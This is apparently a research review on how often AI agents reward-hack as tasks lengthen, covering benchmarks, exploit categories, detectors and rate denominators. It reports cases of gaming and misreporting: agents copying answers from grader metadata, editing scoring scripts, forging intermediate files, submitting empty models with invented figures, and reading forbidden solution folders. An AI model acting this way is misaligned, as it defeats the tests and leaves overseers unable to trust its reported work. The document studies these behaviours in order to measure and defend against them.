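# Measuring how often AI agents reward-hack as tasks get longer

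## What reward hacking is and why task length might matter

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task as its author intended. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding them for good results. Systems trained this way have long found ways to get the reward without doing the task. Evaluators now see the same behaviour in trained language models. Several groups have begun to measure how often it happens, and a few have asked whether it happens more often as tasks get longer.

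The systems they test are agents. A language model by itself only produces text, but it becomes an agent when the software around it, called the scaffold, lets it act. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command, until it declares the task finished or the time runs out. The commands go through tools, typically a command line, a Python interpreter and a way to read and write files. Testers confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that often has no internet access. Afterwards a grader, usually a program but sometimes another language model, scores what the agent produced. One attempt at a task is called a run. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls it a trial and its complete record a transcript or trajectory.

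*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (RHB; Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks that can be joined into chains of up to seven steps. In one task, the agent receives a 50-megabyte log from a computer service and must list the identifiers of all requests that meet certain conditions. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls to parse the log, filter it, remove duplicates, and write the list. In a clear case of reward hacking, an agent running o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, took only two. It searched the task folder, found a metadata file that belonged to the grader and wasn't mentioned in the task description, and copied the identifiers from that file into its answer.

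No one had told the agent to leave the file alone, so it is debatable whether it did anything wrong, but this hardly matters for measurement. NIST, the US standards institute, argued in late 2025 that evaluators should look at whether a solution violates their intent, regardless of what the model understood. Thaman's task was meant to measure log analysis, and o3's run did not measure that skill.

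Definitions also differ on whether an action must score well to count. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action only if it scores highly and developers or users did not intend it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, counts any forbidden or out-of-scope action that serves as a shortcut to the goal, whether or not it succeeds.

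An exploit is one recorded act of reward hacking, such as copying those identifiers or editing a scoring script. The exploit rate is the share of scored units that contain at least one exploit. The unit may be a step, a run or a whole chain, and a rate means little without its unit. For example, if an agent plays ten games in a row and cheats in one, its exploit rate is 10% per game and 100% per series.

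### Disposition, opportunity and success

An agent can only exploit weaknesses that its environment leaves open, so its exploit rate depends on more than how inclined the model is to cheat. Thaman ran the same models in a hardened version of RHB, with the grader's metadata out of reach, protected scoring files and stricter checks between steps. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed (83.2% against 82.8%). With the metadata folder gone, for example, o3 solved the log task honestly. The models were presumably as inclined to take shortcuts as before, but the hardening had shrunk the exploit surface, the set of weaknesses that an agent could exploit.

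How often a model reward-hacks depends on the kind of opportunity as well as the amount. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses in text games so that a program could record every use of them. Each trajectory was a series of three games with memory carried over. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 never opened the file that contained the hidden solution, but it exploited a planted bug in the game's code in 28% of its trajectories. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast opened the solution file in 56.3% of trajectories and exploited the bug in 32%. Neither model has a single rate that applies across environments.

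An agent also needs enough skill to reach the weakness. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that some models, before training in step-by-step reasoning, made too little progress in the more complicated settings to reach the point where hacking was possible. A hacking rate of zero for such a model is therefore not evidence of good behaviour.

The reported rate of reward hacking can depend heavily on whether it counts all exploits or only those that earn credit. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 large software projects, including a C compiler and a clone of the messaging service Slack, and audited 1,300 runs with the help of a language-model judge. Agents took at least one exploit-shaped action, such as probing the grader, in 13.8% of these runs, and submitted work containing a deliberate bypass in 10.2%. No bypass earned the reward, because the benchmark's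 defences caught all 132 that the audit identified. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, every model also attempted to cheat some of the time, and to AISI's knowledge none got away with it in the published results.

An exploit can also produce a correct answer. The o3 run with the metadata file passed as correct because the identifiers were right, but Thaman's logs still recorded it as an exploit. In another RHB task, the agent had to build and evaluate a small machine-learning model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model trained by reinforcement learning, read the submission checker, found that it never loaded the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented performance figures. Its written reasoning described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". The simple checker accepted the submission, and only a recomputation on hidden data exposed it. RHB therefore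 reports correctness and exploitation as separate scores. This seems the only sensible course, because a success rate alone would hide the o3 exploit and a failure rate alone would not show why a run failed.

The way evaluators score runs with cheating can greatly change their estimate of what a model can do. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI agents, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by estimating its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted runs with cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the informative long tasks. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

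### Why longer tasks might bring more exploits

RHB measures task length as the number of steps in a chain, a sequence in which later steps need the output of earlier ones. Length can also mean hours, words of text or lines of code.

The simplest reason to expect more reward hacking on longer tasks is that each step is another chance to cheat, so even a small, constant risk per step adds up. Large tasks may also contain weaknesses that small ones lack. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of single features but not the tests that combined those features. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests. The 90th percentile of this gap grew by about 27 percentage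 points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. They attribute this growth to the connections between parts, which multiply much faster than the visible tests do.

This support is weaker than it looks. The fit was loose (an R² of 0.21, where 1 would be perfect), and the measure doesn't separate exploits from ordinary failures. An agent that works in good faith but builds parts that don't work together leaves the same gap as one that games the tests. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from ordinary failure.

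A better-supported reason is that honest solutions require more work. RHB has a hard variant of each step, with more data, more decoys and tighter budgets, but the same opportunities for exploits. The median honest success took 12 tool calls on the standard variants and 23 on the hard ones. Exploit rates were higher on the hard variants for all 13 models. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the Sonnet 4.5 increase is too small to be significant by itself. Thaman concludes that exploits become attractive once they are simpler than the honest solution. In a chain, an agent that forges an intermediate file may skip all the work that should have produced it. Such forgery was the most common exploit in RHB's chains.

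Long runs also leave time to look around. Roth and colleagues had three models play the word game Wordle ten times in succession, with memory of the earlier games and with the solution sitting in a hidden file. The models often played several games before their first hack. After it, they almost always hacked again. A test that stopped after one game would have missed much of this. (Some of the repetition may only reflect that the pool mixed hack-prone runs with others, and a model that remembers where the file is has no need to find it twice.)

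Finally, an agent on a long task may lose the ability to check its own work. In the first four steps of RHB's main task families, the agent can verify its intermediate results, for instance by counting records. The fifth step is the first that the grader judges against data the agent cannot see, and Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more appealing at that point. In their study of long projects, Desai and colleagues found a sign of inadequate validation in 524 of the 526 failures they could attribute to the agent. This establishes that self-checking is weak on long tasks, but not that weak checking leads to exploits, and most of those failures involved none.

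### Reasons for doubt

If the fifth step in an RHB chain is of a kind that four-step chains lack, a higher exploit rate at five steps may be due entirely to that step, not to the four before it. An agent given only the fifth step, with honestly produced inputs, might exploit it just as often.

Difficulty raises a similar problem, since long tasks tend to be hard ones. Roth and colleagues found that hack rates rose with difficulty across most of their models and games, but they made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, which if anything makes the game shorter. In an older comparison, several things varied at once. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on one set of software tasks, HCAST, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems with time budgets of up to eight hours. METR suggested explanations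 other than task length: the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, the tasks may have been harder, and the scaffold was different.

Runs may also end early. Among the failures that Desai and colleagues classified, 31.4% were timeouts and 7.6% were agents stopping too soon. An agent that gives up at the third step of a seven-step chain never reaches the opportunities to hack in the other four, but its run is counted as a long chain without an exploit. This lowers the measured rate for long chains, so a flat curve would not prove that length has no effect.

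Failures can also make a run longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the horizon a task requires from the one a run ends up with, and points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Sorting runs by how long they lasted therefore partly sorts them by how badly they went. Fixing the number of steps in advance, as RHB does, avoids this problem, but the comparison must still account for the amount of work in each task. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) points out that long tasks are harder partly because they contain more work, and that the interesting question is whether agents perform worse on them than their competence on the separate parts would predict. The equivalent question for exploits is whether a chain of seven steps produces more of them than the same seven steps done one at a time.

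### Reading the curve

Researchers usually plot the exploit rate against the number of steps. Thaman plots a curve for each model, on chains of one to seven steps. A rising curve is easy to understand, but readers may draw conclusions from it that the data don't support.

How the hacking rate changes with task length depends on what the evaluators counted. The rate per chain tends to rise with length even when the rate per step is constant. The rate of attempts can also be far higher than the rate of rewarded exploits; in SWE-Marathon, they were 13.8% and zero. The uncertainty of each point matters too. RHB ran five chains per model at each length, so a single model's rate at a given length can only be a multiple of 20%. Pooling the models gives a smoother line, but the average may not describe any of them, since overall exploit rates in RHB ranged from zero for two Claude models to 13.9%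 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Long tests cost much more than short ones. Each RHB task had a limit of 15 minutes. The agents in SWE-Marathon had between two and ten hours, on projects that would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, and a full round of SWE-Marathon testing cost tens of thousands of dollars. Developers and evaluators will therefore keep judging agents that work for hours partly by how they behave over minutes. If the risk of reward hacking per step stays constant, they can use the rate on a short test to estimate the risk on a long job. But if the risk rises once the agent has had time to explore, or once it can no longer check its own results, a low rate on a short test will make the agent look safer than it is.

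## How chained tasks are built and what length measures

RHB measures length in steps, so the meaning of its curve depends on what a step contains. Thaman wrote four families of tasks with six steps each. In the data-pipeline family, the agent cleans raw event logs, checks the result against a list of rules, extracts features, trains a simple model, evaluates it and tests it on corrupted data. In the log-forensics family, it traces a fault through a computer service's records and writes a script to mitigate it. In the third family, it speeds up a program without breaking it. In the fourth, it rebuilds a dataset from compressed fragments and patches the errors.

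A program generates the data for each step from a number called a seed. A new seed changes the logs and decoys but not the structure of the task. The grader mostly checks steps by recomputing the results. For the first data-pipeline step, for example, it repeats the cleaning and checks that the agent's output has the same format, number of rows and checksum. It marks each step as either correct or incorrect.

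The hard variant of a step has two to ten times as much data as the standard variant and often an extra obstacle, such as overlapping anomalies in the log. Both variants count as one step, so the number of steps is only a rough measure of the amount of work. The median honest success took 12 tool calls on standard variants and 23 on hard ones. If those medians are typical of single steps, three hard steps take about 69 calls, while five standard steps take about 60.

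The agent has a command line, a Python interpreter that keeps variables between calls, and access to the files in one workspace folder, but no network connection. The system prompt, the standing instruction given at the start of a run, lists these tools in three sentences and tells the agent where to find the task and put its output. Thaman deliberately left out any mention of evaluation, integrity or monitoring. Such choices may affect the results, since METR believes that a scaffold's prompts can influence how much cheating it observes. A run ends when the model signals that it has finished, when 15 minutes have passed, or when the model has sent too many malformed tool calls. Failed runs are not retried.

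In the baseline version of the benchmark, the scoring scripts are stored alongside the agent's workspace, which Thaman considers common practice in public benchmarks. In the hardened version, the grader runs outside the sandbox. Even in the baseline, the agent can't see the data used by the hidden checks in the last two steps of each family.

### From single steps to chains

RHB uses these steps in two regimes. In the independent regime, each step is a separate task and counts as one observation. For example, an agent asked to evaluate a model is given a trained one. In the chained regime, the agent does the steps in order and builds on its own earlier output. The whole chain counts as one observation and normally succeeds only if every step does.

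Thaman writes a chain of length L as (T₁, …, T_L), where each T is one step with its data. The steps normally share a seed, so they all concern the same incident or dataset.

In a three-step log-forensics chain, the agent first reads a service log and finds the time window in which the service behaved abnormally. The grader accepts any window that is close enough. Next, the agent picks out the trace IDs (labels for individual requests) that satisfy certain constraints and writes them to a file, which must contain all the required IDs and few others. In the third step, the agent looks up these IDs in request records spread over many files and produces one file with a single correct record for each ID. Without the right IDs from the second step, it doesn't know which records to collect.

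An agent could try to avoid the second step by writing a file of plausible but invented IDs. If the harness, the software that runs and scores the tasks, checked only the format, it would accept this file. RHB's harness therefore also checks earlier outputs against its own recomputation, for example by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from the contents of a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. The invented IDs produce a different hash from the recomputed ones, so the harness rejects the file however well formed it is. (The forgery can still count as an exploit.)

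Without such checks, an agent would not have to do the steps in order. If the grader checked only the last file, the agent could start at the last step and fill in the earlier files with anything in the right format. A seven-step chain might then contain only one step of real work, and evaluators would learn little about long tasks from its exploit rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* draws a related distinction between long tasks and collections of short ones. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

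By this standard, some of RHB's chains are less sequential than their length suggests. In the data-pipeline family, the second step produces a report on the cleaned data, but the third step uses only the cleaned data, not the report. The fifth and sixth steps both start from the model produced in the fourth. Going by the listed inputs, the longest sequence in which each step depends on the previous one's output has four steps: clean, extract, train, and then either evaluate or test on corrupted data. The harness requires the second step's output before it accepts the third, so the agent can't skip the report. But a forged report wouldn't affect later work, whereas forged features would spoil the model and everything after it. The log-forensics chain may have a similar gap, because the second step's listed inputs are the log and the constraints, but not the file with the time window. The window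 therefore matters only if the constraints refer to it.

Recomputation can't distinguish a forged file from an honest mistake, since both differ from the correct answer. It also can't catch an agent that copied the correct IDs from a leftover metadata file. In describing how the chains are built, Thaman doesn't explain how an exact hash would work for the time window, where two honest agents may submit slightly different but acceptable answers.

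The hardened version makes copying and forgery harder. Its harness can require a file to come from a particular kind of command or to contain a token the agent can't forge. It can also plant a random string, different for each instance, that must reappear in the intermediate files. When Thaman tested these measures separately, stricter step checks lowered the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 4.4%, and randomised intermediate outputs lowered it to 5.2%. Two benchmarks with chains of equal length could therefore produce quite different rates just because one checks its intermediate files more strictly.

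RHB also includes MicroRHB, a set of twelve much smaller tasks with 50 instances each. The agent might tidy a table, compare software version numbers or count the functions in some Python files. These tasks check that a model can use the tools at all and give a quick first estimate of how prone it is to exploits. They can also be chained. For example, the result of a version comparison can determine which schema the agent must use in the next task. This is a much weaker link than a list of trace IDs, because the comparison has only three possible results (lower, equal or higher) and an agent that skips it and guesses will quite often continue correctly.

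### Gaps in the published design

Each main family has six steps, but the longest chains have seven, and Thaman doesn't explain where the seventh comes from. The definition of a chain allows "a controlled mapping across seeds" in place of a shared seed, so the extra step might come from a second instance of the same family or from another family. It could also be a MicroRHB task. A step from another family wouldn't naturally need the earlier output, and a repeated step would give the agent a second try at something familiar. Either would make the last point on the curve hard to compare with the one before it.

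Shorter chains seem to start with the first step of a family, since Thaman describes five as the shortest length at which the agent meets a hidden check.

It is also unclear whether the 15-minute limit applies to each step or to the whole chain. If it applies to the whole chain, an agent has on average just over two minutes for each of seven steps, compared with 15 minutes for a single-step task. If it applies to each step, the longest chains can take an hour and 45 minutes. A limit on the whole chain could distort the curve in either direction. Agents with less time per step may take more shortcuts, but more of the long chains would also run out of time before the last steps.

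Agents may not know about the limit, because the system prompt doesn't mention it. The reasoning that accompanied the empty model file referred to time constraints, but this is weak evidence that they knew, since Thaman describes the full traces in the paper's appendix as synthetic reconstructions of recurring patterns. Desai and colleagues chose not to tell their agents the time limit, and acknowledge that this may affect how the agents pace themselves.

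Each step may have its own limit, though this is a guess based on one detail of the hardened version. There, the harness gives the agent only the inputs for the current step and copies any earlier outputs it needs into a read-only folder. The agent therefore probably receives the steps one at a time, which would make a limit per step the natural choice.

Reading the code would presumably settle both questions. Thaman promised to release the task specifications, the harness and the agents' logs on publication, with some grader components and hidden data available under an access agreement. As of November 2026, the paper's page at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had an abstract and a lay summary but no link to code or data. No public repository or later version of the paper seems to have appeared.

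### Other units of length

A step in RHB has no fixed relation to a step in any other benchmark, so evaluators who want a common scale often use human working time instead. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For times of one hour and four hours, this gives two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.) For the rest, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. The result estimates how long a task takes a skilled person. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

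Human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's time horizons with this uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. On a plot of exploit rate against human time, such errors would move the points horizontally, which error bars on the exploit rate wouldn't show.

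Multiplying human time by a fixed factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere it rose roughly with the logarithm of that time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If agents exploit more when honest work is harder, their exploit rate could stay flat between 2 and 30 minutes and then climb, even if length had no separate effect.

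The longest tasks are the hardest to place on this scale. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new round of METR's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the updated set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, though these times are again estimates. The human times for the projects in SWE-Marathon are also estimates, made by the people who proposed the tasks.

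For programming tasks, the amount of code is an easier measure to obtain. Zhao and colleagues count the lines in a reference solution, so a task has the same length for every agent. They call this a coarse proxy, because some small tasks involve difficult interactions and some large ones divide into easy modules. Counting the lines an agent writes would be worse, since one agent in their study wrote 2,900 lines to memorise test inputs instead of building a compiler.

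Tool calls and tokens are the easiest to record, because the scaffold logs them anyway. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.) But both depend heavily on the scaffold. Desai and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the same projects with two scaffolds, and the median run used 0.4 million tokens with one and 4.8 million with the other. In one scaffold, 32% of tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call from the same run, compared with 4% in another. One agent made the same call 877 times in a row.

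Token counts also grow faster than the work. The model's output made up only about 0.5% of the tokens in SWE-Marathon. Most of the rest was earlier text that the scaffold sent again with each call. Suppose every call adds k tokens to the record and the scaffold resends the whole record each time. Then n calls use k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1)/2 input tokens, so twenty calls use nearly four times as many as ten. Scaffolds that summarise or drop old text break this pattern, which makes their counts even harder to compare with those from other scaffolds.

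### Assigned length and chosen length

The more serious objection to tool calls and tokens is that the agent decides how many to use. A designer sets the number of steps, the reference solution or the human time before the agent starts, and the agent can't change them. But an exploit can change the number of tool calls. For example, o3 cut RHB's log task from about eight tool calls to two by copying the answer. Desai and colleagues also found, on a much larger scale, that exploit attempts used 0.05 to 0.45 times as many tokens as honest runs on the same task.

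Sorting runs by the number of tool calls can produce a badly misleading curve. Imagine 100 runs of the log task. In 20 of them the agent copies the answer and finishes after two calls, and in the other 80 it works honestly and needs eight. The exploit rate is 20% per run, but sorting by tool calls gives a rate of 100% at two calls and zero at eight. Someone looking at that curve might conclude that agents behave better on long tasks, even though every run had the same task.

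Sorting runs by tool calls can also overstate the effect of length, because not every exploit is quick. Some exploit attempts in SWE-Marathon took more than 30 or 40 actions. In one run, an agent worked on a C compiler for about 500 actions before it gave up on part of the job and wrote code to produce the outputs the visible tests expected. If many runs go like this, exploits will appear to result from length when both may result from difficulty.

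Adjusting statistically for the number of tool calls doesn't solve the problem, because it compares exploiting and honest runs of equal length, and the exploit itself may have determined the length. When patients in a medical trial stop taking a drug, researchers usually still compare patients by the treatment they were assigned. The equivalent here is to count a seven-step chain as seven steps even if the agent forged four of the files.

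Tool calls can still help describe a task, as long as the count doesn't come from the run under study. An evaluator could take the median number of calls in honest, successful runs by a reference agent with a fixed scaffold, and use it as the task's length for every model. Thaman's medians for the standard and hard variants are close to this measure. They leave out honest runs that failed, so they may understate the work in the hardest tasks, much as human times do when they include only people who finished.

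## Deciding whether a run contains an exploit

An exploit rate depends on the detector, which is whatever labels each run as containing an exploit or not. RHB's detector is a program that checks a log of the run against fixed rules after the run ends. The harness logs every command, every file the agent reads or writes, every attempt to reach a forbidden location and every change to a protected file. If the agent edited a protected scoring script, for example, the program records tampering.

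Thaman sorts exploits into six categories:

| Category, in order of precedence | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Changes the code or files that measure its work | Cuts a speed test from ten repetitions to two |
| Denial of evaluation | Prevents an unfavourable score | Writes code that keeps retrying until the tests time out |
| Sequence manipulation | Skips required steps | Forges the file that an earlier step should have produced |
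| Leakage | Takes answers from material outside the task description | Copies identifiers from the grader's metadata |
| Proxy gaming | Satisfies a weak check without doing the work | Summarises a 2.3-gigabyte dataset in a single vague entry |
| Special-casing | Tailors its answer to the visible tests | Looks up the five file names that the tests use |

(Most of these examples come from the reconstructed traces in the paper's appendix.)

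A run can fall into several categories. The program records them all and marks one as primary, following the order in the table. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's empty model file was sequence manipulation because the agent had skipped the training, but it also looks like proxy gaming because the agent exploited a weak checker. Sequence manipulation comes first in the table, so it is the run's primary category. If the primary category contains several exploits, the program picks the most severe as representative, or the earliest if they are equally severe.

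The order of precedence doesn't affect the exploit rate, because a run counts once however many exploits it contains. It does affect the breakdown by category if that counts only primary categories. Thaman's text lists sequence manipulation (31%) and leakage (24%) as the most common categories. A figure caption instead lists sequence manipulation and tampering (19%) and puts their total at over half, but only the first pair adds up to more than half. The representative exploit may not be the first one in the run, so these labels aren't enough to calculate a per-step hazard. The logs would show when the first exploit happened, but the paper doesn't report it.

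The rules don't count harmless exploration as an exploit. An agent that lists a folder's contents is usually finding its way around, so this counts only if the agent also accesses grader metadata or protected files.

Some of the published rules are unclear or very broad. One flags reading the metadata folder under the "reduced file access" condition, but that condition removes the folder, and o3's flagged read happened when the condition was not applied. Another treats a missing output field as a sign of proxy gaming, though the agent may have forgotten it. A third, as worded, would count even a scratch file in the task folder as attempted tampering. Honest slips such as forgotten fields and scratch files presumably become more common as tasks get longer, so they could raise the measured rate on long chains without any increase in reward hacking.

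### Held-out tests and model judges

Held-out tests can flag possible exploits without the list of suspicious actions that fixed rules require. The evaluator hides some of a program's tests and suspects any submission that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tried this on 154 hard programming-contest problems. Three commercial coding agents made 14 submissions that fitted the pattern. On review, seven were reward hacks, three were rough heuristics that worked for many inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case.

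The hidden tests also missed as many hacks as they caught. The published tables add up to 14 hacks in all. In the other seven, the agent either passed the hidden tests as well or failed some of the visible ones. (SpecBench's gap between visible and hidden pass rates rests on the same comparison.)

Gabor and colleagues also flagged any change to the test files. Google's Gemini agent triggered this flag at least five times by deleting the test script after its program had passed, apparently because it was trained to tidy up. RHB's tampering rules could produce the same false alarm.

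A language-model judge can take such context into account. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 judged 308 submissions using the problem statement and the final program. It missed two of the 12 hacks and wrongly flagged three honest submissions. Four of these five errors were on problems with faulty or ambiguous tests. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, the judge missed the same share of hacks (16.7%) but flagged 4.6% of honest runs, compared with 1% in EvilGenie.

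Short programs are easier to judge than long transcripts. *RH-Detect* (2026) compared judges on six collections of open-ended tasks. The four strongest judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two collections with long tool-use transcripts than on the other four. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a judge the task, transcript and reported result for each of 40 runs, but no record of what happened on the grader's side. The judge missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than chance. The sample is small, but the problem is plausible because a transcript shows what the agent tried but often not whether it affected the score.

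Identifying which command was the exploit is even harder. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) numbered the commands in 169 transcripts with hacks and asked models to pick out the hacking ones. Four leading models had F1 scores between 50.9 and 53.0 out of 100. F1 combines the share of hacking commands that a model found with the share of its flagged commands that were hacks. GPT-5.6 Sol found about 69% of the hacking commands, but only about 55% of the commands it flagged were hacks. If a per-step hazard is calculated from such labels, many first exploits could be assigned to the wrong step.

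Rules and judges can make up for each other's weaknesses. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, an audit by the security company Dreadnode, studied agents on capture-the-flag challenges, where the agent must break into a system to obtain a secret string called the flag. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each transcript first. It did well on short ones but overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, such as a search for flag files around step 200. (The average transcript had about 111 messages.)

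Kouremetis and colleagues therefore added a program that scans for suspicious commands and web searches. On its own, this program raises too many false alarms. For instance, it reports a command that prints the flag file even if the agent sent it to the target system as part of the intended attack. The judge then reviewed each disagreement in context, and a human decided the remaining cases.

### Planted exploits

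An evaluator who plants the exploits doesn't need to interpret a transcript. In Hack-Verifiable Environments, Roth and colleagues wrap each game in a layer of software that handles every action. A planted exploit is a function h(observation, action), which equals 1 if the action triggers the exploit in that situation and 0 otherwise. Besides the solution files and the bugs in the game code, the benchmark has exploits for two-player games, where the agent can read its opponent's instructions or add text to what its opponent sees each turn. (The bug in Wordle accepts words that are too short and fills in the missing letters correctly.)

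Each of 12 models played five three-game trajectories in each of 21 games. Roth and colleagues averaged each model's hack rate over the four kinds of exploit. These averages ranged from 8.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, extended the method to more realistic work. Terminal Bench consists of 89 command-line tasks, such as recovering a database or modernising old COBOL code. A script adds a folder called "admin" to each task, with the reference solution and the tests inside. File watchers record every read or write of these files. Five agents attempted all the tasks under five prompts, for a total of 2,225 runs. The table shows the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed a planted file:

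| Model | No warning | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid an information leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read the admin folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

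Specific instructions nearly eliminated the behaviour in four of the five models. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked more often after a vague warning than after none, but each condition had fewer than 90 runs, so the difference could be due to chance. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it could still run the files it had been told not to read.

The watchers detect that the agent accessed a file, but not why. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The run still counts as a hack like any other. A command that searches every file in the workspace would presumably trigger the watchers too. Roth and colleagues say that a README in the folder tells agents to keep out, but the text they print only explains what the files are for.

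The watchers also can't detect exploits outside the folder, so the rates are lower bounds. There may be many such exploits. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit in which three models, asked to look for weaknesses, found judge-confirmed exploits in 47 of the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench 2.0. The hack-verifiable version uses a later release with 28 revised tasks. That release should have fewer weaknesses, but it probably still has some.

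A model's hacking rate on planted files is also a poor predictor of how often it uses other exploits. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by cheating, the models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, they hacked at most 2%. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench.

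The type of exploit may also affect when agents cheat. With the vague warning, half of the first hacks in the Terminal Bench study came in the first quarter of the run, perhaps because agents notice the folder when they first list their files. This figure covers 160 runs, but the paper's table lists only 113 runs with a hack in that condition. In the Dreadnode audit, cheating mostly meant searching the web for published solutions, and without instructions against it, the median first attempt to cheat came 42% of the way through the run. One agent worked honestly for more than 200 messages before it searched.

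### What to divide by

Even with perfect labels, the exploit rate depends on the denominator. Kouremetis and colleagues tested 22 models on 23 challenges with three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. In the 506 runs without any instruction against cheating, agents cheated in 167 (33.0%), which measures how often they try to cheat. They passed 210 of the 506 runs and cheated in 78 of those passes (37.1%), which is the share of passes that are suspect.

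By the same counts, agents cheated in 30.1% of the runs they failed (89 of 296) and passed by cheating in 15.4% of all runs without the instruction. Instructions against cheating lowered the share of runs with cheating to 20.1% across all three prompts (300 of 1,495 usable runs).

An earlier audit of the same benchmark found cheating in just 3.4% of successful runs. It covered different models and used a narrower definition of cheating than Kouremetis and colleagues, who count a search for a published solution even if the search finds nothing.

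The choice of denominator can also change how models compare. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. A Kimi model reward-hacked in 20.8% of all its runs, but in 46.8% of the runs where it engaged with the task. GPT-5.4's rate was 50.0% by either count, so Kimi looks much less prone to reward hacking than GPT-5.4 only when all runs are counted.

Dividing the number of exploits by the number of passes can create a false trend when the rate is plotted against chain length. Suppose agents pass by cheating in 10 of every 100 chains at any length, and honestly complete 80 of 100 single-step chains but only 30 of 100 seven-step chains. The exploit rate per chain is 10% at both lengths, but the rate per pass rises from 11% (10 of 90) to 25% (10 of 40) because honest passes become rarer. RHB avoids this by dividing by all chains.

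### How far to trust the labels

Thaman checked RHB's classifier by hand on 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs. Three of the flagged runs were false positives, in which the agent had listed a folder but not used the metadata. None of the unflagged runs contained an exploit.

The 6% that Thaman calls a false-positive rate is the share of flagged runs that were clean. The term usually means the share of clean runs that a detector flags, which is much lower here. The exploit rates of the 13 models average 4.6%, so the classifier flags about 46 runs in 1,000. If 6% of those flags are wrong, about three of the roughly 957 clean runs were flagged, or 0.3%. This estimate assumes that the classifier misses no exploits and that the audited runs were typical.

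Missed exploits are the bigger worry. Zero misses in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.1% (95% Clopper–Pearson interval), which is large given that measured exploit rates range from zero to 13.9%. In the example of 1,000 runs, about 43 of the 46 flagged runs would be real exploits, and up to 68 of the 954 unflagged runs could be exploits too. At that upper limit, the true exploit rate would be about 11% instead of 4.6%, and the classifier would miss about 60% of all exploits.

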